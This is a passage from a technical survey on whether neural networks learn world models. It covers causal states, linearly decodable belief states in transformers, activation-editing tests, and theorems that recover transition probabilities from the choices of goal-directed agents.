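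The quality of the internal map was one cause of these differences. In a separate version of the experiment, supplying the true coordinates inside the network raised accuracy from 0.17 to 0.90, while supplying shuffled coordinates left it at 0.17. Failure to generalise after fine-tuning can therefore be a sign of a poor representation, as assumed in the reply. It also follows that one pretraining run is a weak basis for judging an architecture.

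Plain fine-tuning hid the difference between networks with good and poor maps on familiar questions, because those with poor maps changed their activations to fit the training task. Median accuracy on these questions was 0.89. When Yang and Park penalised changes to the activations, accuracy on familiar questions ranged from 0.10 to 0.86, and the networks that did well on them also tended to do well on the mixed ones. Nobody seems to have added this penalty to the inductive bias probe. An investigator could run the probe with and without the penalty, and compare the results with a linear readout from the frozen network. If only unrestricted fine-tuning failed, the fine-tuning would be the likely cause. If all three failed, the case against the representation would be much stronger.

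## Testing predictors of random processes

In the games and maps discussed so far, a continuation is either legal or illegal after a given prefix. Suppose a dealer tosses one of two biased coins and now and then secretly swaps it for the other. Any string of heads and tails can occur, so the same suffixes are legal after every prefix, and by the Myhill–Nerode theorem there is only one state. But the prefix still helps predict what comes next, since a run of heads makes it more likely that the dealer is using the coin that favours heads. An investigator testing a predictor of such sequences therefore has to compare the probabilities of suffixes, not just whether they are legal.

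### Causal states

The definition of equivalence needs only a small change. Write P(x | s) for the probability that the process continues with suffix x after prefix s. Two prefixes s₁ and s₂ are equivalent if, for every suffix x,

P(x | s₁) = P(x | s₂).

In *Computational Mechanics* (2001), Shalizi and Crutchfield call the resulting classes causal states. *Data Smashing 2.0* (2019) calls the same relation "probabilistic Nerode equivalence".

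Causal states behave much like Myhill–Nerode classes. If token a follows two equivalent prefixes, the longer prefixes are equivalent too, because

P(x | s₁a) = P(ax | s₁) / P(a | s₁),

and both terms on the right are the same for s₂. The current causal state and the next token therefore fix the next causal state, even though the token itself is random. Shalizi and Crutchfield also prove that causal states predict the future as well as the whole past does. Apart from cases of probability zero, any other grouping that predicts equally well only splits causal states into smaller pieces.

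Two sequences whose continuations have the same probabilities also have the same legal suffixes, but sequences with the same legal suffixes can differ in those probabilities, as the coins do. In Othello games made of uniformly random legal moves, the two definitions agree, because the legal suffixes determine how many moves are legal at each step and therefore every probability. Games between people can have finer causal states, since earlier moves also show how well the players play.

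Causal states can be built up in stages. The first stage groups pasts that give the same probabilities for the next token, the second splits these groups by the probabilities for the next two tokens, and so on. Predicting the next token requires only the first stage, so the main experimental question is whether trained networks keep the distinctions added in later stages.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

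A hidden Markov model describes a process like the dealer's. It has a finite set of hidden states and, for each token x, a table T⁽ˣ⁾ whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process produces x and moves to state j, given that it is in state i. An observer who knows the tables but sees only the tokens can work out a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. If the row of numbers η is the current belief, Bayes' rule gives the belief after token x:

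η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (the sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾).

Suppose coin A lands heads 80% of the time, coin B lands heads 20% of the time, and the dealer swaps coins after 10% of tosses. The two tables, side by side, are:

| Coin in use | Heads, then A | Heads, then B | Tails, then A | Tails, then B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.72 |

The observer starts with the belief (0.5, 0.5) and sees heads. The entry for A is 0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.37, and the entry for B is 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.13. Dividing by their sum, 0.5, gives the new belief (0.74, 0.26). If the second toss is tails, the entries are 0.74 × 0.18 + 0.26 × 0.08 = 0.154 and 0.74 × 0.02 + 0.26 × 0.72 = 0.202, and the belief becomes about (0.43, 0.57). It doesn't return to (0.5, 0.5) because the dealer may have swapped coins since the first toss.

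A belief determines the probability of every future, so two prefixes with the same belief belong to the same causal state. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) notes that the converse also holds unless the model has redundant hidden states. Each additional head in a run gives a slightly different belief, so this process has infinitely many causal states but only two hidden states.

(Some authors use the term more broadly. For Teoh and colleagues, a belief state is any summary of the prefix that predicts the future as well as the prefix does. The complete prefix satisfies that definition too.)

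### Reading beliefs from a transformer

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether next-token training leads a network to represent these beliefs. They trained four-layer transformers, with 64 activations per layer at each position, on sequences from two hidden Markov models. They then ran all possible inputs of up to ten tokens, calculated the correct belief b for each one, and used linear regression to fit

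b ≈ Wa + c,

where a is the list of activations. This is a linear probe that predicts probabilities instead of labels.

The first process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. At each step it moves to each of the other two states with probability 0.05, then produces the new state's most likely token with probability 0.85. Each belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one hidden state. The beliefs that can result from token sequences form a fractal. The regression recovered this fractal from the last layer with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

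The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when Shai and colleagues fitted the regression to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped every input to the middle of the triangle, so the fractal wasn't an artefact of fitting many activations to a chosen shape.

Mess3 is not a demanding test, however, because its beliefs and next-token probabilities are linear functions of each other. The same is true of the coins, where the probability of heads is 0.2, plus 0.6 times the belief in A. Such beliefs are not "emergent" in the sense of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, since a simple map recovers them from the output.

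### Same next token, different futures

The second process separates the two. Random–Random–XOR, or RRXOR, produces two random bits and then a third that is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ, and repeats this in blocks of three. An observer who joins partway through has to work out where the blocks begin. The sequence 1001 is enough, because neither 100 nor 001 is a possible block. A block must therefore begin at the third token, and the next token must be 1. After that token, the observer is in the first of these situations, and one more token leads to one of the other two:

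| Tokens so far | What the observer knows | Probability that the next token is 1 | Possible next two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10011 | A new block is about to start | 1/2 | 00, 01, 10, 11 |
| 100110 | The block's first bit is 0 | 1/2 | 00, 11 |
| 100111 | The block's first bit is 1 | 1/2 | 01, 10 |

A network that kept only the information needed to predict the next token could merge all three. RRXOR has 36 belief states, and many have the same next-token probabilities.

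Shai and colleagues couldn't recover the beliefs well from any single layer, but they could from the activations of all layers together. The distances between belief states in the network's representation closely followed the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95), but not those between the next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). The network therefore represents distinctions that don't affect its next-token prediction.

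The evidence for RRXOR is less thorough than for Mess3. The regression's fit did improve as the network's predictions improved, but Shai and colleagues describe the shuffling and the split into fitted and held-out inputs only for Mess3. There are only 2,046 binary sequences of one to ten tokens, and four layers supply 256 activations for each, so the regression could overfit. Repeats of the RRXOR test should include both controls.

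Shai and colleagues explain the result by noting that two prefixes with different futures will eventually require different next-token probabilities. A recurrent network has to keep the distinction between them, because its running summary is its only access to the past. The argument is weaker for a transformer, which can look back at earlier positions. Shai and colleagues also cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Perfect prediction therefore doesn't require the linear representation, which training happened to produce.

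### How attention replaces step-by-step updating

Bayes' rule updates a belief one token at a time, whereas a transformer's attention draws on all earlier positions at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) shows how one-layer transformers handle this difference on Mess3. Attention computes how far each earlier token alone would shift the belief about the present hidden state, and adds up the shifts. If x is the probability of moving to each of the other states, a token n steps back has a weight proportional to (1 − 3x)ⁿ. The sum isn't quite the correct belief, and the rest of the layer corrects it.

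According to this account, the weights have to alternate between positive and negative when x is above 1/3. Attention weights can't be negative, so networks with one attention head should predict worse in these cases. They did, and a second head fixed the problem.

These networks represent the current state, but they have no component that takes one belief and returns the next. Their attention weights encode what they have learned about how the hidden state changes. The taxi network trained on random walks, by contrast, seemed to update its position step by step.

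### Whether the network uses the beliefs

Shai and colleagues didn't edit any activations. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) edited the activations of the same Mess3 network and found that edits along the directions that read beliefs best had almost no effect on its predictions. They compared ordinary regression with ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and with a method that learns directions from the effects of edits. The table gives mean squared errors. The second column compares the network's predictions after an edit with those the new belief implies.

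| Method | Error in reading beliefs | Error after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Learned from edits | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The reason lies in how regression sets its weights. Along each principal direction of the activations, the weight is

covariance with the belief / (variance of the activations + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples and λ is the size of the penalty. Without a penalty, a direction in which the activations hardly vary can get an enormous weight from a tiny covariance. A single such direction held 91.5% of the squared weight in the ordinary regression. Testing on held-out inputs didn't expose the problem, because the ordinary regression still read beliefs better than the ridge regression did.

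Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing λ by the effect of edits. This slightly weakens the safeguard of fitting a probe before looking at outputs, so it would be sensible to choose λ on one set of edits and report results on another. Their edits also can't show that the network uses more than next-token information, since Mess3 beliefs contain no other information.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing that in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six open language models, none trained for the task, prompts of 20,000 tokens from each of 40 hidden Markov models. Linear probes at the best layer predicted the beliefs with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99. For two of the four families of processes, the activations predicted beliefs better than the true next-token probabilities or their logarithms did. The results were mixed for a third family,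 and the activations had no advantage for the fourth, Mess3, as the theory implies.

Short-range patterns account for some of the high R². Activations from sequences with only these patterns also gave high values for most families, so the advantage over such baselines is more informative than the R² itself.

When Balcells and colleagues replaced the belief at the last ten positions, the models' predictions moved towards those implied by the new belief. A random belief didn't produce those predictions. But a new belief usually changes the next-token probabilities too, and that change alone could explain the effect. The researchers also made edits that left the next-token probabilities unchanged. Probes could detect the altered belief in later layers, but it is still unknown whether it influences later predictions.

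RRXOR would allow a direct test, though nobody seems to have published it. After 100110, an investigator could edit the network's belief from "the first bit is 0" to "the first bit is 1". The next prediction should stay at one half. If the next token is 0, the network should predict 1 after it instead of 0. Success would be strong evidence that the network uses the extra information. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the network could still read the true first bit from an earlier position.

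### Larger worlds and ordinary text

Shai and colleagues point out that a realistic board game has far more states than a network has activations, so a network can't give each state its own dimension. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) studied one possible solution, which is to keep a separate belief about each independent part of the state. They trained transformers on five independent processes whose outputs they combined into single tokens. A joint belief over all five processes would vary in 242 dimensions, but separate beliefs need only 10. About 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the trained network's activations. Othello-GPT saves dimensions in a similar way by representing each square of the board with separate directions.

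After some tokens were replaced with random ones, separate beliefs about the world's parts no longer captured everything useful for prediction. The networks still represented separate beliefs early in training, and added dimensions later if the noise was strong enough. An investigator who finds separate beliefs therefore can't assume that the world's parts are independent.

Nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) avoids this problem by generating text that depends on a hidden variable with eight states. Ridge regression could recover a noisy version of the correct belief from a model trained on this text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches for similar structures in pretrained models, where the hidden states are unknown, but says there is no established way yet to confirm that these structures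 are beliefs.

### Comparison with the Othello results

Vafa and colleagues suggest that Othello networks group boards by their legal next moves. In random games every legal move is equally likely, so this grouping is the first stage in building causal states. The RRXOR network kept distinctions from later stages, so its result may seem to conflict with their suggestion.

Shai and colleagues looked for the correct beliefs anywhere in the network, whereas Vafa and colleagues looked at which distinctions shaped its guesses after fine-tuning. A network can store a distinction but make little use of it when learning something new.

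In both the RRXOR network and an Othello network, the layers nearest the output seem to represent information better when it matters for the next token. The RRXOR network's last layer didn't represent the beliefs well, and Rofin and colleagues found that squares irrelevant to the next move become relatively harder to read in the Othello network's deeper layers.

RRXOR would be a better test of the grouping idea than Othello, because pairs of Othello boards with the same legal moves are rare. An investigator could give each of the 36 belief states a random label, fine-tune the network to predict the labels, and check whether it separates states less well when they share next-token probabilities. Probing every layer of the same network would show whether the distinctions it failed to make were absent or just unused.

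### States for a limited observer

Whether merging two states counts as an error may depend on how far ahead anyone will look. Nixon (2026), in *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, builds this into the definition of a state. In his setting, an observer repeatedly chooses an action and receives an observation, up to a fixed final step. Each observer is a controller with a limited number of memory settings, which determine its actions. For two histories h and h′ of equal length, he defines

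d(h, h′) = the largest value, over all controllers π in a chosen family, of W(P^π(future | h), P^π(future | h′)),

where W is the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Histories with d = 0 form a single state.

Nixon proves that the model with merged states gives every controller in the family the same distribution of observations as the original world. No model built from histories does this with fewer states, and the smallest model is unique apart from the names of its states. Removing controllers from the family can merge states but never split them.

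The five-position line shows how the number of states depends on the horizon, using the legality of moves instead of their probability. An observer who looks one move ahead can't tell positions 2, 3 and 4 apart, and so distinguishes three states. An observer who looks two moves ahead distinguishes all five.

Memory matters less than the description suggests, because it limits only how the observer chooses actions, while d compares the complete sequences of observations that follow. If an investigator only watches random transcripts, there are no actions to choose and only the horizon matters. A horizon of one token gives the grouping by next-token probabilities, so a network that used this grouping would have the right states for an observer who looks only one token ahead. Memory would matter in a test like the attacks on chess networks, where a program chooses half the moves.

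In a test of a sequence predictor, the investigator would first fix a horizon, then count two prefixes as equivalent if they allow the same suffixes up to that length. In cumulative Connect-4 with 1,000 rows, the shortest suffix that separates a first move in column 1 from a first move in column 2 has 1,000 moves. With a horizon of 100, this pair would move from the distinction test to the compression test, and the network would have to allow the same suffixes of up to 100 moves after both. Distinction recall would count only boundary suffixes within the horizon. Vafa and colleagues already search only short suffixes, but they do so to estimate the full score, whereas here the limit would be part of the definition.

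The choice of horizon needs a reason independent of the results, because with a horizon of one, a network could pass while ignoring everything beyond the next token. For the taxi rides, the 100-move limit is a natural choice. Tests on random processes also need a tolerance, since estimated probabilities never match exactly. Nixon allows a tolerance and bounds the resulting error in expected reward when rewards depend smoothly on what the observer sees.

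The theorem doesn't make the states easy to compute, because the exact procedure takes time that grows exponentially with the horizon. Nixon's experiments use small planning problems instead of trained networks. For Othello or the street map, an investigator would still have to sample suffixes up to the chosen horizon.

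## Extracting a transition model from a goal-following agent

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel, Bellot and Everitt prove that if an agent is good enough at reaching goals, its choices reveal how likely each action is to lead to each next state. "World model" here means a model of how actions change the state. The proof starts from what an agent can achieve, whereas the tests so far examine a network's activations, its predictions or what it learns from further training. The conference proceedings list the paper as Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), *General agents need world models*.

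### Environments, goals and failure rates

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities stay fixed, and the agent always sees the current state. The agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions, so it can recover from any mistake. A world model is a set of estimates P̂(s′ | s, a), each within a known error of the true probability.

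The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is an ordered list of several of these, and its depth n is the length of the list. A composite goal is met by completing any one of several sequential goals. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a composite goal is that of its longest alternative.

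Agents rarely do as well as possible, so the theorem allows a failure rate δ. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent must succeed with a probability of at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable probability. If the best possible policy reaches a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must reach it at least 72% of the time. The theorem also assumes that the agent is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action given the same history and goal.

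### The error bound

Theorem 1 states that the policy of such an agent determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is √(0.42/90), or about 0.07. The table shows how the bound for P = 0.3 changes with depth and failure rate.

| Failure rate δ | n = 11 | n = 101 | n = 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
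| 0 | 0.205 | 0.065 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 0.216 | 0.068 | 0.022 |
| 0.5 | 0.290 | 0.092 | 0.029 |
| 0.9 | 0.648 | 0.205 | 0.065 |

Greater goal depth can compensate for a low success rate. An agent whose success rate is only a tenth of the best possible for every goal of depth 1,001 must encode this transition probability as precisely as a perfect agent limited to depth 101.

The bound is weak for rare events. With P = 0.001, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, it is about 0.005, nearly five times P. The agent could treat such a transition as impossible and still meet the requirement.

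### Finding the switch

The proof is a procedure that anyone can run on an agent. It estimates one transition probability at a time by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals.

Suppose that the line of three positions is slippery. At position 1, the action "right" moves the token to position 2 with probability 0.3 and otherwise leaves it where it is. The investigator wants to recover this 0.3. The agent's goal is to try "right" at position 1 ten times in total, returning to position 1 between tries, and to end up with one of two results:

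- at most r successes, if its very first action was "right";
- more than r successes, if its very first action was "stay".

The first action therefore reveals which result the agent is aiming for. After that it has little influence on the outcome. It can always get back to position 1 eventually, because every state is reachable and there is no time limit, and each try succeeds with probability 0.3 whatever else it does. If X is the number of successes in ten tries, the best achievable probabilities are simply P(X ≤ r) and P(X > r):

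| r | At most r | More than r | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | More than r |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than r |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | More than r |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | At most r |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most r |

An optimal agent switches at r = 3, choosing "more than 2" at r = 2 and "at most 3" at r = 3. An investigator who doesn't know that P is 0.3 can use these choices to bound it. The first is better only if P is at least 0.259, and the second only if P is at most 0.355, so P must lie between these values.

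A suboptimal agent may take the worse option, but only if its probability is at least 1 − δ times that of the better one. With δ = 0.1, the agent still has to switch at r = 3, since 0.38 is far below 0.9 × 0.62, but the interval inferred from the switch widens slightly, to about 0.25 to 0.365. With δ = 0.5, the agent could switch at r = 2, 3 or 4.

The general bound follows in a few lines. Let N be the number of tries. If the agent picks "at most r", then P(X ≤ r) ≥ (1 − δ)P(X > r). The two probabilities add up to one, so

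P(X ≤ r) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).

If it picked "more than r − 1" just before, the same reasoning gives P(X ≥ r) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). When δ is zero, both right-hand sides are 1/2, which makes r a median of X. To see how far r can be from the mean when δ is larger, Richens and colleagues use a version of Chebyshev's inequality. It says that X is t or more standard deviations above its mean with probability at most 1/(1 + t²), and likewise below it. If r is t standard deviations from the mean, then 1/(1 + t²) must be at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), which simplifies to t² ≤ 1/(1 − δ). The mean is NP and the standard deviation is √(NP(1 − P)), so

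|r − NP| ≤ √(NP(1 − P)/(1 − δ)).

Dividing by N gives the error of the estimate r/N. Each try requires two sub-goals (go to the state and act, then get the required result), and the first action requires one more, so N tries require a depth of n = 2N + 1. For example, 50 tries require a depth of 101. Substituting N = (n − 1)/2 into the error gives the theorem.

The bound is conservative, allowing an error of 0.14 for the ten tries above and a perfect agent, even though the switch determines P to within 0.06. For small δ and large n, Richens and colleagues instead use the estimate (r − 1/2)/N and show that its error shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n. An investigator who assumes a value for δ can also compute the exact interval from the binomial distribution, as in the example.

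The paper's overview of the proof gives the median number of successes as ⌊P(N + 1)⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. This is the usual formula for the mode, the most likely number of successes, which can differ from the median. With ten tries and P = 0.26, the formula gives 2, but the probability of at most 2 successes is just under one half, so the median, where the agent switches, is 3. The full proof uses the correct definition of the median, so the error doesn't affect the theorem.

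The published pseudocode also starts its search at r = 1, although the proof starts at 0. If a transition never happens, a competent agent already picks "at most 0", so r/N correctly gives an estimate of zero, which a search from 1 would miss. The search also doesn't need to try every r in turn, since a binary search finds a switch among 50 tries with about six questions.

### Agents that look one step ahead

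The bound divides by zero at n = 1, so it gives no information about agents with only immediate goals. Theorem 2 shows that such agents don't need a world model, so the failure at n = 1 is not just a weakness of the proof. Even if an agent is optimal for every goal of the form "be in one of these states after your next action", its policy puts no limits on any transition probability.

Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to lead to the target states. Its choices show that one action is at least as good as another, but not how good either is. In a world where all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal. Any set of choices is therefore consistent with any value of the probability in question, from 0 to 1.

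The either-or goals avoid this problem because they are defined by a count of successes. With r = 2, for example, the agent chooses between "at most 2" and "more than 2" successes in ten tries. To choose well, it has to compare the probability of success with a fixed threshold, and changing r changes that threshold.

### Twenty states and five actions

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount. They estimated the transition probabilities with a simpler version of the procedure, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. The table gives the mean error of the estimates.

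| Maximum goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

(The paper describes these as averages over all combinations of state, action and next state. They are probably averages over the outcomes that can actually occur. Two probability distributions over 20 outcomes can't differ by more than 0.1 per outcome on average, and 0.155 is well above that.)

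The extraction worked even though every agent failed completely (δ = 1) at some goals of every depth, so Theorem 1 gave no useful bound on the error in the extracted model. The agents did much better on average, and the error fell at about the predicted rate of 1/√n as the depth n of the goals they could handle increased.

The complete failures are less damaging than they sound, because long runs turn small errors in belief into huge failure rates. Suppose a transition has a probability of 0.52 and the agent believes it is 0.48. If the agent can choose between aiming for 50 successes in a row and 50 failures in a row, it picks the failures. Its chance of achieving the goal is then (0.48/0.52)⁵⁰, or about 2%, of the best achievable, so δ is 0.98 on this goal even though the agent's belief is off by only 0.04. An investigator can still read off that belief.

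A more serious limitation is that these agents already had explicit world models. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its training steps and planned with the estimates. Richens and colleagues note that if an agent is nearly optimal according to its own model, the procedure recovers that model, even if it is wrong. The experiment seems to have recovered the agents' own estimates in this way. There are 100 pairs of state and action, so 10,000 steps give about 100 visits to each. An estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 visits is off by 0.03 on average, and the errors level off at almost exactly that value. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model an agent already has, but not that an agent without a built-in model would acquire one.

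Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, with Richens among the authors, tested agents of the second kind. These agents learn only Q-values, estimates of the total reward that follows an action in a given state, with later rewards counting for less. For a goal g, the estimates should satisfy

Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [reward(s′, g) + γV(s′, g)],

where the sum runs over next states s′, γ is the discount on future rewards and V(s′, g) is the value of being in s′. Normally P is fixed and training adjusts Q. Letcher and colleagues keep Q fixed and solve for P, with one equation per goal.

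A single goal may not be enough. If the goal is the middle of a five-position line, positions 2 and 4 are equally far from it and have the same value, so the Q-values can't show which of them a move leads to. With a second goal at one end, the two positions have different values. In general, a world with random outcomes needs at least as many goals as states, while in a finite deterministic world one goal is nearly always enough.

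Letcher and colleagues recovered the dynamics of three versions of a small maze almost perfectly, using 1, 4 and 20 goals respectively. The more random versions required more goals. They also extracted a model from an agent that had learned to move a simulated two-joint arm to four target positions. A new policy trained entirely inside this model was close to optimal at reaching specified joint speeds, a task the original agent had never practised. This is better evidence that goal-directed training produces a model of the dynamics. But the method needs the agent's Q-values, so it doesn't work when an investigator can see only the agent's choices.

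### Agents that choose at random

Theorem 1 assumes a deterministic agent, but many trained agents pick their actions partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to random policies with a failure rate below one half. For these policies, the investigator finds where the agent's preferred first action switches.

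This method requires a failure rate δ below one half. An agent that knows nothing can toss a coin between "at most r" and "more than r" and succeed half the time. No agent can have a success rate above 1, so the coin-tossing agent's failure rate on these goals is at most one half. When δ is below one half, an agent must favour the better option whenever that option's best achievable probability exceeds 1/(2(1 − δ)). For δ = 0.1 this threshold is 0.56, so only nearly even choices are uninformative.

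With N tries and L = log(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)), the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N.

For P = 0.3, 50 tries and δ = 0.1, this comes to about 0.11, compared with 0.07 for a deterministic agent. Both values shrink in proportion to 1/√n.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) also drops the requirement that the agent do reasonably well on every goal. Nayebi assumes only a low average failure rate over all transitions and all values of r, and bounds the average error. He adds up the agent's probabilities of choosing "more than r" for r from 0 to N, subtracts one half and divides by N, instead of looking for a single switch. One odd answer then shifts the estimate by at most 1/N. This method is therefore better suited to agents like those in the experiment, which do well on average but fail badly on some goals.

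But deeper goals no longer make the guarantee arbitrarily precise, because Nayebi's bound on the average error always stays above the average failure rate. An agent with an average failure rate of 5% could have an average error of 0.05 no matter how deep its goals are.

### Agents that cannot see the state

*General agents contain world models* leaves open what happens when the agent sees only part of the state. Cifuentes proves that his result for random policies still holds in this case, with the same error bound. Surprisingly, it holds even in worlds where every state looks the same to the agent.

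The reason is that the goals have no time limit. After its first action, the agent can move entirely at random and still do as well as with any other strategy, because it will eventually take the right action in the right state often enough to complete all N tries. It doesn't need to know where it is, or even notice that it has succeeded.

This also shows that the goals require little of the agent in the fully observed case. Only the first action matters, and choosing it well takes knowledge of P and, as Cifuentes says, some arithmetic. A sceptic could object that the procedure in effect tests whether the agent thinks P is above or below a series of thresholds, so naturally the answers contain P. On this view, the theorem's substantive claim is its assumption that a general agent would answer such questions well. That assumption is reasonable for an agent that can handle any goal up to depth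 n, but doing well on ordinary tasks doesn't establish it. Cifuentes suspects that the result for hidden states might fail if agents were also judged on speed, since wandering at random would no longer be optimal.

Cifuentes's proof also requires goals that refer to the true states. If goals refer only to what the agent observes, and every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities.

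Nayebi shows that in that case an investigator can recover the agent's predictions of what it will see, though these don't necessarily determine how the hidden states change. The agent bets on whether a certain observation will follow a given series of actions. A yes-or-no bet reveals only whether the agent considers the observation more likely than not. To estimate the probability the agent assigns, the investigator lets it choose between betting on the observation and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and varies that chance. With K lotteries whose chances of winning are evenly spaced, the mean squared error of the estimate is at most twice the average failure rate plus 1/(4K²). For a perfect agent and ten lotteries, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05.

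### Runs of successes and failures

Cifuentes's last theorem only requires the agent to handle goals with at most two alternatives, a much smaller class. His proof uses much the same choices as the 20-state experiment. The agent chooses between r successes in a row and s failures in a row, which it can achieve with probabilities of at most Pʳ and (1 − P)ˢ respectively. Comparing the two determines the ratio log(1 − P)/log P, and therefore P.

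If P is again 0.3 and s = 10, two successes in a row have a probability of 0.09 and ten failures in a row have a probability of 0.028, so an optimal agent goes for the successes. Three successes in a row have a probability of 0.027, so the agent switches to the failures. This places P between 0.245 and 0.302, a narrower range than the ten-try procedure gave above.

For a deterministic agent with δ below one half, the error shrinks as (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n of the general bound in Theorem 1. (The original procedure does slightly better for a perfect agent, with an error that shrinks as 1/n.)

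Some of these goals are so unlikely to be met that an investigator can't measure the agent's failure rate by watching it try. At P = 0.3, for example, fifty failures in a row happen about once in 56 million attempts. The investigator can still check which option the agent chooses. With goals that count successes, the better of the two options always has a probability of at least one half, so an investigator can also run the agent and check that it succeeds reasonably often.

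### How many goals the proof needs

The papers differ on how many goals the original proof needs, but both are right because they count different things. Richens and colleagues write that their proof uses only "a small subset" of the possible goals, about n of them. Cifuentes presents his version as needing far fewer goals than theirs, which he describes as exponentially large.

As stated, Theorem 1 requires competence at every composite goal of depth n. Cifuentes calculates that the number of these goals is doubly exponential in n (the exponent itself grows exponentially). Limiting goals to two alternatives makes the number singly exponential.

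The proof uses only one either-or goal for each value of r, which is about N goals per transition. For the whole environment, Nayebi gets a total proportional to n|A||S|², where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states. For 20 states, 5 actions and 50 tries, there are 2,000 transitions and roughly 100,000 goals.

The original proof needs few goals, but each is very long when written out in full. A composite goal is a list of alternative sequences, so "at most r successes" has to list every order in which the successes and failures could come. Together, the two sides of the choice cover all 2ᴺ orders of N tries, which is 1,024 sequences for ten tries and about 10¹⁵ for 50. Each of Cifuentes's run-based goals contains only two sequences, and their length grows in proportion to the number of tries. The length of a goal matters for an agent that reads goals as formulas, but much less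 for one that understands "at most three times out of ten".

### Competence at every depth

Richens and colleagues point out that for any δ below 1, the recovered model becomes as accurate as one likes if n is large enough. This requires the failure rate to stay put while the goals get longer, which real agents are unlikely to manage. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that it can't happen for deterministic agents that look only at the current state and are less than perfect at some goal. If such an agent reaches 95% of the best success rate on one goal, then on the goal of doing the same thing 50 times it reaches at most 0.95⁵⁰, or 8%, of the best. (The proof assumes that the agent goes about each repetition as it would a single attempt.)

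The theorem is therefore most informative when applied at a fixed depth, using the agent's failure rate at that depth. Even then, one goal that the agent handles badly raises δ for every transition, including those it has learned well.

Lu and colleagues respond by certifying transitions one at a time. They ask for exactly r or exactly r + 1 successes, and for δ below one half they bound the error by

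1/(2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

For P = 0.3, 50 tries and δ = 0.1, this gives 0.04 instead of 0.07. But the second term doesn't shrink as the goals get longer, and beyond about 300 tries the original bound is tighter.

The method also requires the true transition probabilities, or at least good estimates of them, in advance, because it certifies a transition only if its true probability lies in the interval implied by the agent's choices. In the experiments, the certified transitions had much smaller errors than the rest, but the selection rule itself makes that likely.

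The original procedure returns a number for any deterministic policy, including that of an agent that answers every question the same way. Lu and colleagues prove that for an agent that does badly on a set of goals, one can construct a different world in which the same behaviour counts as competent. The agent's choices alone therefore can't show whether the extracted probabilities describe the real environment. To claim that they do, an investigator has to measure how well the agent performs there or compare some of the probabilities with observed frequencies.

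## Whether the theorems apply to sequence predictors

Theorem 1 covers agents that take goals, and its proof depends on giving them either-or goals. Othello-GPT can't be given such a goal because its only input is a list of moves. The taxi networks are closer to goal-taking agents because every prompt includes a destination.

### A destination as a goal

"Eventually reach this intersection" is a goal of depth one, where the error bound in Theorem 1 divides by zero, so a network that finds good routes without a coherent map would not contradict the theorem. Theorem 2 shows that some agents with goals of depth one need no world model, but it covers only goals for the very next step. A destination may be many turns away, so Theorem 2 doesn't show whether finding routes requires a world model either.

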